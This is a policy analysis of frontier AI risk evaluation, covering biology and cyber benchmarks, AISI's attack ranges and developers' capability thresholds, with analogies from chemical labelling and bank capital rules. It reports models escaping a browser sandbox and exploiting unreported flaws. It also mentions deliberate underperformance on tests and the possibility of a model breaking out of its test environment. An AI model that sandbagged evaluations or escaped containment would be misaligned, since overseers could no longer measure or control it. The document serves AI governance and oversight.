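| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Best score from several versions of the model, some without safeguards | Unclear whether it crosses the lower threshold; safeguards applied anyway. Below the upper threshold |
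| GPT-5.5 | Above the 22.1% expert baseline | 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio | High; safeguards applied |

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't test under the same conditions. OpenAI used 350 questions, which can't be the benchmark's original set of 322. The companies also describe the 22.1% expert baseline differently, Anthropic as an average and OpenAI as a median. A difference of a few points between their scores would therefore mean very little.

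Anthropic had decided in advance that a VCT score would be notable if it matched the experts' average. Opus 4.6 scored more than double that average and Mythos Preview scored higher still, so this marker could no longer distinguish one model generation from the next. OpenAI's expert baseline had the same limitation, since every model in its comparison beat it.

Results on other tests were less alarming. Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs, but no weapons experience, to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The biologists who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic had decided beforehand to consider an average below 1.8 notable. Mythos Preview therefore fell well short of Anthropic's own marker on the protocol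 test, although it had far surpassed the one for VCT.

OpenAI's results were also mixed. Every model it tested did worse than a consensus of experts at finding errors in published laboratory protocols. On a separate test of the practical knowledge that laboratory workers learn on the job, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer, scored 81.67%.

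Both companies had high VCT scores and conflicting evidence from other tests, and both applied strong safeguards. They may have responded similarly because their thresholds are similar, or because both tend to be cautious when the evidence is unclear. We can't tell which from two companies that acted alike. A more useful comparison would include a developer that looked at similar evidence and concluded that its model was below its threshold. Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its biological threshold. If that model scored as well as Mythos Preview on the same VCT questions, with equally good elicitation, this would be an example in biology of the same result leading to different actions.

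### Zero Energy and OpenAI's Critical level

Once models could finish TLO, AISI needed harder tests. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path of its own. AISI worked on the network for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

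Two OpenAI models beat AISI's hardest cyber test the first time AISI tested them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

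AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet its Critical threshold. Here a government body used its own test to judge a company's risk rating, which had not happened with any of the TLO results. The two models that OpenAI rated Critical got through in every completed run, while the one it rated High never did. Zero Energy also resembles the unaided attacks on hardened targets in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

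The match isn't perfect, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but that was appropriate because OpenAI's rating is about ability.

Zero Energy confirmed a rating that OpenAI had already made. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September, three months before AISI published, based on its own tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-defended browser and took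 control of the host computer, and it combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, delayed its release, and planned to give a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities first. The Critical threshold in OpenAI's framework seems to have changed what the company did, because it requires safeguards even during development. But OpenAI might have slowed down anyway, since its model had just broken out of a browser.

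AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test models from other developers. Without OpenAI's published definition of Critical, AISI could not have said that the Astra results supported a Critical rating. If an Anthropic or Google DeepMind model finished the range, its developer's framework would have no equivalent level to compare the result with.

### How far a handful of cases can go

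The Mythos Preview case shows that a developer without a threshold may still restrict a dangerous model, and the GPT-5.6 case shows that a risk level doesn't always determine the release decision. But neither case shows how often developers would be that careful.

The comparisons are also uncontrolled. Anthropic and OpenAI differ in their customers, dealings with governments and the evidence they collect, any of which could explain a difference in how they release models. The sample is probably biased too, because both companies publish their risk assessments and give AISI access to unreleased models. A developer inclined to ignore a worrying score has less reason to do either, so the cases in which a missing threshold did the most harm may be the least likely to become public.

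Zero Energy could provide a fairer test if each developer announced, before AISI ran its model, what it would do if the model succeeded. Outsiders could then compare the developers' promises with one another, and later with what the developers did.

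## What does a common suite achieve without agreed thresholds?

The case for measuring first depends on governments, insurers, researchers, rival companies and others using the scores, not on a score making a developer do anything. Some of these groups have much stronger reasons to use the scores than others.

### OpenAI's call for common measurements

OpenAI made a version of this case on 21 September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. Under the plan, the United States would lead an international effort to write technical standards for frontier models, working through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other countries' AI safety institutes. The standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide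 whether to put them into law. OpenAI modeled the plan on aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority.

The standards OpenAI proposes would use capability benchmarks, but they are not quite a common suite of biological and cyber tests. OpenAI lists three areas for them to cover: how much companies have automated AI research, how people oversee that research, and how companies report incidents. Two of these already involve thresholds, because someone would have to decide which automated research processes call for immediate human review and where one level of incident severity ends and the next begins.

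The proposal could hardly have avoided this. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that American and Chinese officials had just discussed notifying each other when an AI incident reached the level of a national security risk. Two governments can't keep a promise like that unless they roughly agree on where that level is.

OpenAI doesn't think measurement is enough, either. In a separate policy statement, it promised to push for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop, and in November it proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It seems to think that countries should agree on both measurements and limits, and that measurements are the easier place to start.

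According to the Frontier Model Forum, a comparison between two models means little unless testers prompt both in the same way, repeat the runs, and check that neither model saw the answers in training. Testers also have to work out whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance. A developer can do all this for its own models but rarely for a rival's unreleased ones, so somebody else has to run the tests or set the testing rules.

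### Who would use the scores

**Outsiders could apply their own cut-offs.** A developer's threshold reflects the harms it has chosen to worry about. OpenAI reserves "severe harm" for the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and leaves smaller harms to its other safety measures. An insurer that covers hospitals against ransomware would want to act long before harm reached that scale. If it had TLO results for every major model, it could decide, without any developer's agreement, to require its clients to tighten their network security once any publicly available model completed the attack in, say, one run out of ten.

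Governments may be better placed than developers to interpret a score. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the US government has classified intelligence, expertise in defending against biological and other weapons, and secure computing facilities that no company can match. Officials who know what a particular group is trying to build, and where it is stuck, can judge whether a model would help that group. But they have to be willing to act on that judgment, and they need the score before release if they want to influence it.

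Customers are less likely to press developers for safer models. For a bank's security team, a high score on a cyber test is a reason to buy a model, because it means the model is good at finding flaws. Publishing hazard scores could even encourage developers to compete for higher ones.

**People could ask a developer why its risk level doesn't fit its score.** They can already ask, but the developer can reply that its test was different. A common suite would remove that reply. The developer might still have a good answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both had one in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, despite similar TLO results. But the question has to come from somebody the developer can't easily ignore. Journalists and researchers can only embarrass a company. A government tester is in a stronger position because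 American developers already let CAISI evaluate models before deployment, when a question could still change the outcome.

**Trends across developers could give warning.** A company's own test history shows how fast its models are improving. Pooled results also show when an ability has spread to several companies, and how long it takes to reach models that anyone can download. AISI, for example, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests, a comparison that requires pooled results. A hospital or power company could use this estimate as a rough deadline. Once a closed model can carry out an attack, defenders have perhaps half a year before an attacker can run a similar model without safeguards.

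This benefit depends on defenders using the time and on testers keeping the series going as benchmarks become saturated. To link the results, testers have to run the old benchmark and its replacement on some of the same models. The Frontier Model Forum treats low saturation as a condition for a useful comparison, since a benchmark that every model passes can't rank them.

**Results from a common suite would give negotiators data for a later agreement on thresholds.** They could check which past models a proposed threshold would have caught. AISI's results already allow this on a small scale. A threshold of one complete TLO attack in ten runs would have caught Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but none of the eight earlier models. A threshold of completing half the steps on average would also have caught Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had put on general sale. People who disagree about what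 "significant uplift" means could at least discuss whether Anthropic should have sold that model.

The lack of such data is an obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposals for US law, objects that they rely on measurements and definitions that don't exist. There is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing more of the work of building their successors), loss of control, or even cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, together with the companies it would be measuring. The critique also mentions a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition four years after Congress passed it. That delay is a reason to start measuring early, since methods left for later could also take years.

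Publishing benchmark scores before agreeing on thresholds can make agreement harder. Each company can then see exactly which proposed thresholds would bind its current models, and will presumably argue for one just above their scores. Companies might agree more easily on a threshold that none of their models is close to, but by the time there is enough evidence to choose a sensible one, some company usually has a product that exceeds it.

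**Companies wouldn't each have to build the same tests.** Good tests are expensive. AISI and a security firm worked on Zero Energy for five months, and few small developers could afford to do the same. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* makes a similar argument for sharing evidence. The Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found, will write specifications that outside assessors can check systems against, so that one institution can trust and reuse another's work. To make this possible, OpenAI wants assessors to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results.

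Of the five benefits, this one depends least on people who have no stake in the tests, because the developers themselves save money. They still have to accept results from a test they didn't design, and someone has to pay to maintain it and keep its questions secret. Sharing a test also means that if the questions leak into training data, or the test misses an important route to harm, every company that relies on it will be wrong at the same time.

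### Staying level with the last release

Developers can already use scores without settling how much ability is dangerous. They can compare a new model with one they have already assessed, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The new model passes if it is less capable than a model that was judged safe without safeguards. It also passes if it is about as capable as a model that specific safeguards made safe, provided that it gets similar safeguards.

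This comparison works best for models behind the frontier. A developer's newest and largest model is expected to outscore all earlier ones, so the comparison can't rule out added risk, and the developer has to answer harder questions about what the model would enable. A qualitatively new ability, such as operating a computer, may also need its own assessment even if the model scores lower on the usual tests.

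Companies usually compare a new model with one of their own earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline. A new company has no earlier model, but a common suite would let it compare its model with another company's, and might let it clear a modest model in days. The new company would still need to know what safeguards the other model had, which it can't learn from a capability score.

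Using the most capable model on the market as the reference has a weakness. In a hypothetical example, three developers follow the rule that a new model may score no higher than the best model already released. The score is the percentage of steps a model completes on a shared cyber test, and the best model at the start scores 40%.

| Release | Developer | True score | Highest earlier score | Within the rule? |
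|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | B | 39 | 40 | Yes |
| 3 | C | 55 | 40 | No |
| 4 | A | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| 5 | B | 54 | 55 | Yes |

Developer C may have tested its model with poor tools, measured a score of 40, and learned the true score only after release, so it needn't have been reckless. A and B then followed the rule, yet both released models that scored well above the level all three had accepted at the start. No later release brings the accepted level back down, and another lapse of the same size would raise it to 70.

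The Forum's version of the method is stricter because the reference must be a model that someone has judged safe, not just one that is on sale. That would stop A and B from relying on C's model once everyone knew about the mistake. Until then, C's model would still qualify.

The accepted level can also rise without a lapse, because scores are noisy. Suppose developers agree to hold back a model only if it does significantly better than the reference, and the reference completed TLO in three runs out of ten. A new model tested ten times would have to complete it at least nine times for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided Fisher exact test). A model that succeeded eight times would not count as significantly better, and could become the next reference. More runs would help, and so would keeping the same reference model for years. But a reference that never changes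 is close to a shared threshold, and developers would have to agree on which model to use.

### When a rival has already released

Some frameworks let a developer consider other companies' models when deciding what protections its own model needs. This is based on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, guarding a new one may do little to stop them.

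OpenAI's April 2025 framework included such a clause. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) reports that the company may change its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI added that it wouldn't do so lightly and would still keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the change to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, so the wording may change.

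The clause affects safeguards more than ratings. OpenAI's biological baseline is fixed at 2021, so a rival's release wouldn't stop a model from being rated High, but it could change the safeguards that High requires. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective, presumably than the rival, limits how weak those safeguards could become, but the limit depends on the rival's own safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could keep its promise with fairly weak ones.

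Other frameworks deal with rivals differently. Anthropic requires approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for a risk report that relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models. Meta builds the comparison with rival models into the threshold itself, so an equally capable rival model could keep Meta's model below the threshold. Meta would then have no safeguards to relax, because its framework wouldn't have required any.

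OpenAI could honestly invoke its clause only if it knew that the rival's system was dangerous and had worse safeguards than its own. A common suite helps with the first requirement. If OpenAI claimed that a competitor's model was as good at network attacks as its own, anyone could look up both results, so an exaggerated claim would be easy to expose.

True claims would also become easier to make, and there would probably be many of them. If open-weight models keep reaching the level of closed ones within four to seven months, a developer that loses customers because of its safeguards could soon point to a published score and argue that the safeguards no longer serve a purpose. The developer would sometimes be right, because nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public, and restricting a similar model then mainly inconveniences honest users. The argument is much weaker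 if the rival offers its model only through an online service, because the rival could still withdraw the model or add protections. It would have less reason to do so after everyone else had matched it.

A common suite could limit this by publishing each model's release condition and safeguards next to its score. Outsiders could then check whether a rival's model was available without comparable safeguards. They still couldn't tell from this information whether it was acceptable for another company to relax its safeguards, because that depends on how much added danger is too much.

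### Chemical testing

Governments have shared test data without sharing thresholds before. From 1981, OECD members accepted one another's safety data on chemicals, as long as the laboratories had followed agreed methods. A manufacturer could test a substance once and submit the results in many countries, but each country still decided which results made the substance hazardous.

A common measure of toxicity is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, expressed in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A lower number means a stronger poison. If a substance has an LD50 of 250, a country that calls anything up to 500 toxic would label it toxic, while a country with a cut-off of 200 would not, even though both accept the same laboratory report.

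Differences of this kind were common. *A Guide to The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling*, from OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, explains that cut-offs for acute oral toxicity varied so much that a product could be classified as hazardous in one country and not in another. Four American agencies each had their own labelling requirements. Some multinational companies estimated that their products faced more than 100 different sets of rules on communicating hazards. In an example from MySafetyLabels, a seller of safety labels, a product containing 0.9% of a chemical that sensitizes the airways would have been regulated in Canada but not in the other places compared.

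A UN committee adopted common classes in December 2002. A pocket guide from CSUDH, a Californian university, lists the cut-offs for swallowed substances: Category 1 covers an LD50 of up to 5, Category 2 up to 50, Category 3 up to 300, Category 4 up to 2,000, and Category 5, for weaker poisons, up to about 5,000. The substance with an LD50 of 250 is in Category 3 in every country that uses this part of the system.

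According to OSHA, regulators should accept existing test data when they classify chemicals under the new system, which avoids repeating the tests and killing more animals. Countries could keep their older measurements and change only the cut-offs. This is good evidence that measuring first makes a later agreement easier.

The chemicals case is poor evidence that measuring first produces an agreement. The UN's common classes came twenty-one years after the OECD's decision. OSHA's guide attributes them mostly to a political mandate from the 1992 Earth Summit, and the technical work took another ten years. The UN system is voluntary. Countries choose which parts to adopt, and national authorities decide how to manage the risk. The system gained legal force through rules such as the American workplace standard in eCFR's *Hazard communication*, whose requirements are meant to be consistent with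 it.

AI is a harder case. The toxicity of a pure substance stays the same, so a careful test from 1985 could still be useful in 2005. A model's score is less durable because later users may draw out abilities that the tester missed. AI tests can also become saturated, unlike LD50 tests. Models went from first completing TLO to beating Zero Energy in about eight months. At that pace, common data would be useless by the time common classes arrived 21 years later.

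Governments also wrote the cut-offs for chemicals, and manufacturers had to follow them, whereas AI developers write most of their own. A mislabelled drum of solvent mainly endangers the people who handle it in the country that chose the lax cut-off, but a model released under one company's lax threshold can help someone attack people anywhere, including the customers of a company with a stricter one.

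## Why might agreement on the trigger matter more than comparable scores?

Refusals, vetting procedures or tight security around the weights might stop someone from misusing a model, but a test score doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them.

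Thresholds mostly determine when a model needs those safeguards. OpenAI requires them before it releases a model rated High, but that requirement doesn't cover a model just below High.

If two developers take the same test but keep their own thresholds, their scores become comparable, but their safeguards may not change. A developer that never considered a score of 55 dangerous has no new reason to do so after learning that a rival also scored 55. Outsiders couldn't tell from the scores why either company chose its threshold. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international standards for managing risk and found that the frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a threshold, or how it uses a test result to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm.

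### Two models that score 55

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each have a model that would score 55 out of 100 on a common suite of cyber tests. A adds safeguards to any model that scores 40 or more, while B waits until 70. A's trigger is stricter because it takes effect at a lower score. The outcome depends on whether the companies share a test, a trigger, both or neither.

| | Each has its own trigger | They share a trigger |
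|---|---|---|
| **Each has its own test** | A adds safeguards and B doesn't. Outsiders can't tell that the models are equally capable | Both promise to act on the same wording. A says its model has crossed the line, B says its model hasn't, and nobody can check |
| **They share a test** | Both publish a score of 55. A adds safeguards and B doesn't, and outsiders can see the difference | Both publish a score of 55, and both owe safeguards if the trigger is 55 or lower |

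If two developers share a test but not the threshold that triggers safeguards, outsiders can see when one developer treats an equally capable model less strictly than the other does. But that model stays unguarded unless one of those outsiders can put pressure on its developer.

If companies share only the trigger, they can define it only in words, because they have no common scale for setting a number. Suppose companies A and B both promise to add safeguards once a model gives meaningful help to a novice attacker. A's testers use good tools and long runs, and conclude that their model does. B's testers put less effort into elicitation and conclude that theirs doesn't. B may be careless, dishonest or even right, but everyone else has only B's word that it kept its promise.

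Vague wording is one obstacle to agreement. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that people could reasonably disagree about what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. The paper cites UK government advice that thresholds should rest on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. When each developer keeps its tests private, observers don't have the same information, so even good wording can't meet that standard.

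Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a useful example because its wording is unusually precise. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic said it didn't think the model had met the threshold, but was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. But no outsider could have worked out either answer from the published definition.

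Now suppose A and B agree on a floor of 50 on the common suite. Both models have crossed it, and anyone who can read the scores knows it. B must add safeguards or publicly break its promise. A can still act at 40, because a floor allows stricter triggers.

Agreement on the trigger matters more than comparable scores in the sense that the trigger is what changes B's behavior. But it can only do so with a common measurement, because a trigger of 50 means nothing until the companies agree what the 50 refers to. Companies can share a test without agreeing on a trigger, but outsiders can check a shared trigger only if the companies also share a test.

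### Pressure from the weakest trigger

Attackers can choose which model to use, and they would go to B's, which is as capable as A's and has no safeguards. A's safeguards then mostly stop people who can't switch or don't think to. For everyone else, the effective trigger is the laxest one in use, which is B's 70.

AI companies have also said that one developer's precautions do less to reduce risk if others don't match them. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, says its framework would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic warns that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

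Competition can make this worse. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a trigger that is weaker or harder to verify, its rivals come under pressure to match it. Companies could then keep loosening their rules in response to one another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals using the two models would together cause $100 million of damage a year, and that safeguards would cost each developer $20 million a year in lost sales. If only A adds safeguards, most of its criminal users switch to B's model and the damage falls to $90 million, so A loses $20 million to prevent $10 million of damage. If both add them, the damage falls to $20 million, so together they lose $40 million to prevent $80 million of damage.

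A developer that cared about the damage as much as its own sales would add safeguards if it expected its rival to, but not otherwise, so it would mainly need assurance that the rival would add them. A developer that cared only about sales wouldn't add them whatever its rival did, so someone would have to force it to.

Anthropic describes itself as roughly the first kind. It dropped its early promise to pause in February 2026, and GovAI reports that Anthropic's main justification was that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Some of its commitments apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too. A rival's verdict on its own private tests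 is a poor basis for that confidence. A common test would be better, provided the companies had also agreed which results call for action.

The evidence for a race to the bottom is mixed. Anthropic withdrew a promise because of what its rivals might do, but it also says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Developers also sometimes hold back alone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up. That is hard to reconcile with a simple race, but the pause is very recent and doesn't show whether Anthropic could keep it up for a year while competitors sold better models.

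OpenAI's chief scientist seems to see restraint by individual companies as a stopgap. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common "until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki calls for turning frameworks like OpenAI's and Anthropic's into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

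### A common trigger in the wrong place

Nobody knows at what score a model becomes dangerous, so developers could agree on the wrong number. Suppose the danger in the example actually starts at 60. Then B was right not to worry about its model at 55, and a common floor of 50 would make it restrict a harmless product. A floor of 70 would be too lax, and the damage would depend on whether A kept its stricter trigger or relaxed it to match.

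| Arrangement | Harmless models with safeguards | Dangerous models without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| No common floor | A's from 40 to 59 | B's from 60 to 69 |
| Floor of 50, A stays at 40 | A's from 40 to 59, B's from 50 to 59 | None |
| Floor of 50, A relaxes to 50 | Both companies' from 50 to 59 | None |
| Floor of 70, A stays at 40 | A's from 40 to 59 | B's from 60 to 69 |
| Floor of 70, A relaxes to 70 | None | Both companies' from 60 to 69 |

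If A stays at 40, a floor of 70 changes nothing. The floor makes things worse only if A treats it as all it has to do. Then both companies are wrong, and A's caution no longer makes up for B's mistake.

A might well relax its trigger. Once the industry has declared that models need safeguards at 70, A's sales team can reasonably ask why the company is turning away customers at 45. An agreement could make relaxing harder by requiring each developer to publish its own trigger and justify any move toward the floor.

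Losing A's safeguards would matter less if attackers could choose between models, because they could already use B's dangerous models without safeguards. It would matter more if A were the only company with a model scoring above 60, or if the danger came from the model itself, for example if it broke out of a test environment while A was still developing it. B's laxness wouldn't make A's precautions against that pointless.

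A floor that is too high is worse than one that is too low, because it leaves dangerous models unguarded, while a low floor inconveniences customers and may delay useful products. Tests also tend to understate ability, so a model that scored 52 before release might really be at 62, and a floor of 50 would have caught it. Both are reasons to set the floor somewhat below the best guess, though not so far below that companies refuse to sign.

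### Same score, different release

A common trigger could also be too blunt, because developers release models in different ways. Anterola and colleagues account for this by applying a multiplier to the extra harm expected from a model that the public can use through an online service. They scale the estimate down for restricted access and may scale it up for downloadable weights.

Suppose a model that scores 55 would add $200 million a year in expected harm if offered through a public service. If limiting access to vetted customers multiplied that harm by 0.1 and releasing the weights multiplied it by 3 (both multipliers are invented), the expected harm would be $20 million a year with vetted customers and $600 million with open weights. Safeguards that suited the public service would be excessive for the vetted customers and inadequate for the open weights.

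Developers could still share a trigger if they varied the required safeguards by release condition, or they could agree on a lower trigger for open weights. Either way, they would need rough estimates of the multipliers. Anterola and colleagues treat their own multipliers as illustrative assumptions and say the evidence on release conditions is the weakest part of their cyber model.

Even with comparable scores and a shared trigger, two companies may not provide comparable protection if they haven't agreed on safeguards. If A and B agree only to act at a score of 50, B could add a filter that any determined user can get around and claim to have kept the agreement. The companies would at least need to agree on the minimum that the safeguards must achieve, such as how much effort it should take to bypass them.

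### Bank capital

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for more than a decade. A bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, to absorb unexpected losses. The minimum is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. Regulators let many large banks estimate those risks with their own models, subject to approval. These banks therefore share a trigger but use their own tests, and a bank that estimates its risks to be low needs less capital.

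In *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the Basel Committee, an international body of banking supervisors, compared how 32 large international banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The differences could move some outliers' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%. According to *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), 22 of the 32 banks would have stayed within one point of the benchmark.

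AI developers could easily end up in the same position, agreeing that one model is better at hacking than another without agreeing that either is dangerous. The banks differed most over government debt. The Committee thought this might be partly because borrowers of this quality rarely default, which leaves little data. AI developers have even less experience of the disasters they are trying to prevent.

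The Committee also gave banks identical hypothetical trading portfolios. Business Standard reported that in the first of these exercises, which covered 15 banks, one bank's capital figure was more than twice another's. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) attributed about a quarter of the variation to supervisors, who multiply the models' results by a safety factor. Some used a factor of 3 and others 5.5, so a model result of €10 million could mean €30 million of capital in one country and €55 million in another. Giving every bank the same model wouldn't have removed that difference, just as a common suite wouldn't change B's trigger.

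A second exercise, covering 17 banks, used harder portfolios. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that, for the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was 24% to 30% of the average. When the Committee held three of the main modelling choices constant and recalculated one common risk measure, the variation fell by only about a third.

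These and other studies helped lead to a common minimum, called the output floor. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes the variation as "unacceptably wide" and cites banks' incentive to keep their risk estimates low. Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula would give. In an example that Arnal and Lannoo take from the Committee, a bank's own methods give 76 and the standard formula gives 140, so the bank must use 72.5% of 140, or 101.5. If it has to hold 8% in capital, its requirement rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still well below the 11.2 that the standard formula alone would require.

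Regulators already had a common minimum ratio, but the studies showed that it meant little when banks measured risk so differently. Regulators responded with a common measurement that limits how far a bank's own model can lower the requirement. Similarly, an AI agreement could let developers keep their own tests and judgment but require safeguards when a model scores high enough on the common suite, even if the developer's own assessment is reassuring.

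The common measurement would have to be independent of the developers' judgment. In the exercise with 17 banks, the banks used their own models to calculate an existing floor for one complicated type of portfolio, and the Committee found that this floor varied between banks more than any of the models' own results. The Committee also thought some variety in models was desirable, because banks that all modelled risk in the same way could make the financial system less stable. The output floor preserves some of that variety, and an AI floor could too if developers kept running their own tests.

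A misplaced trigger is more serious in AI than in banking, where capital requirements rise gradually. A bank that slightly underestimates its risk holds slightly too little capital. With a single AI trigger of 50, a model that scores 49 may get no extra safeguards. Developers could reduce this problem by introducing lighter safeguards at lower scores.

Banking also shows how an early number can stay in place after it is outdated. An older capital floor was based on the first Basel standards, which many banks and countries no longer used, and countries had interpreted it differently. An AI trigger would go out of date much faster. An agreement could include an expiry date, but every revision would give companies another chance to lobby for a weaker trigger.

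The European Union is phasing in the output floor and won't reach 72.5% until 2030, thirteen years after the Committee agreed on it. According to Arnal and Lannoo, the European Banking Federation has already asked for changes, including a lower percentage. Some officials want changes too. *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms* (Alexander, 2026) reports the argument that supervisors have already dealt with the variation by repairing the banks' models. But Arnal and Lannoo say that substantial variation remained after the European Central Bank's review of those models, which led to more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to banks' risk-weighted assets.

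The United States insisted on the floor during the 2017 negotiations and has since rejected it, according to Risk.net's *Europe's next chore*. This is only a partial retreat, because the American proposal of March 2026 would also abolish most of the internal models that the floor was meant to restrain. The proposal would keep them for trading risk, however, and Arnal and Lannoo warn that in some cases a bank could use the standard figure whenever it was lower than its own model's. The common measure would then act as a maximum instead of a minimum. Developers negotiating a floor for AI would have to rule this out explicitly, so that a low score on the common suite could never override a more worrying result from a company's own tests.

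## Can a benchmark score carry a threshold at all?

A common suite and a common trigger both depend on test scores that track danger. If the scores don't, the suite lets outsiders compare the wrong thing, and the trigger takes effect at an arbitrary point. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety advises developers not to base a threshold decision on any single test, and concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence would be enough. There are good reasons for the same doubts in the benchmarks themselves, even if one discounts the Forum's view because its members are the companies that a fixed trigger would constrain.

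### Three requirements for an indicator

Nobody can directly observe how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, therefore use indicators, measurements of a model that stand in for that increase. Uplift studies and tests by expert attackers would give fuller evidence, but they are expensive, and each covers one model that will soon be out of date. Reports of real incidents are too rare. That leaves benchmarks, which testers can run cheaply on every model.

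Murray and colleagues accept a benchmark as an indicator only if the best models score well below the maximum, other researchers accept the benchmark as a meaningful measure, and experts in the field agree that its tasks match what an attacker would have to do. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied these requirements to the main candidates. These candidates included Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, and a set of long-form questions about biological threats that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific.

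| Benchmark | Saturated? | Validated by others? | Relevant to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes, at about 93% | Yes, several companies use it | Partly: separate puzzles, not a whole attack |
| TLO | No: the best average was 22 of 32 steps | Partly: AISI has run it on many models, but nobody else has replicated the results | Highly: a whole attack |
| VCT | No: about 52% for leading models, 22% for experts | Yes, OpenAI and Anthropic both use it | Partly: practical skill at one stage of a project |
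| Long-form biothreat questions | Yes | Yes | Partly: mostly early planning |

TLO came out best, but it has probably become saturated since July. OpenAI's newest models have completed Zero Energy, a much harder range, so they would presumably complete TLO nearly every time.

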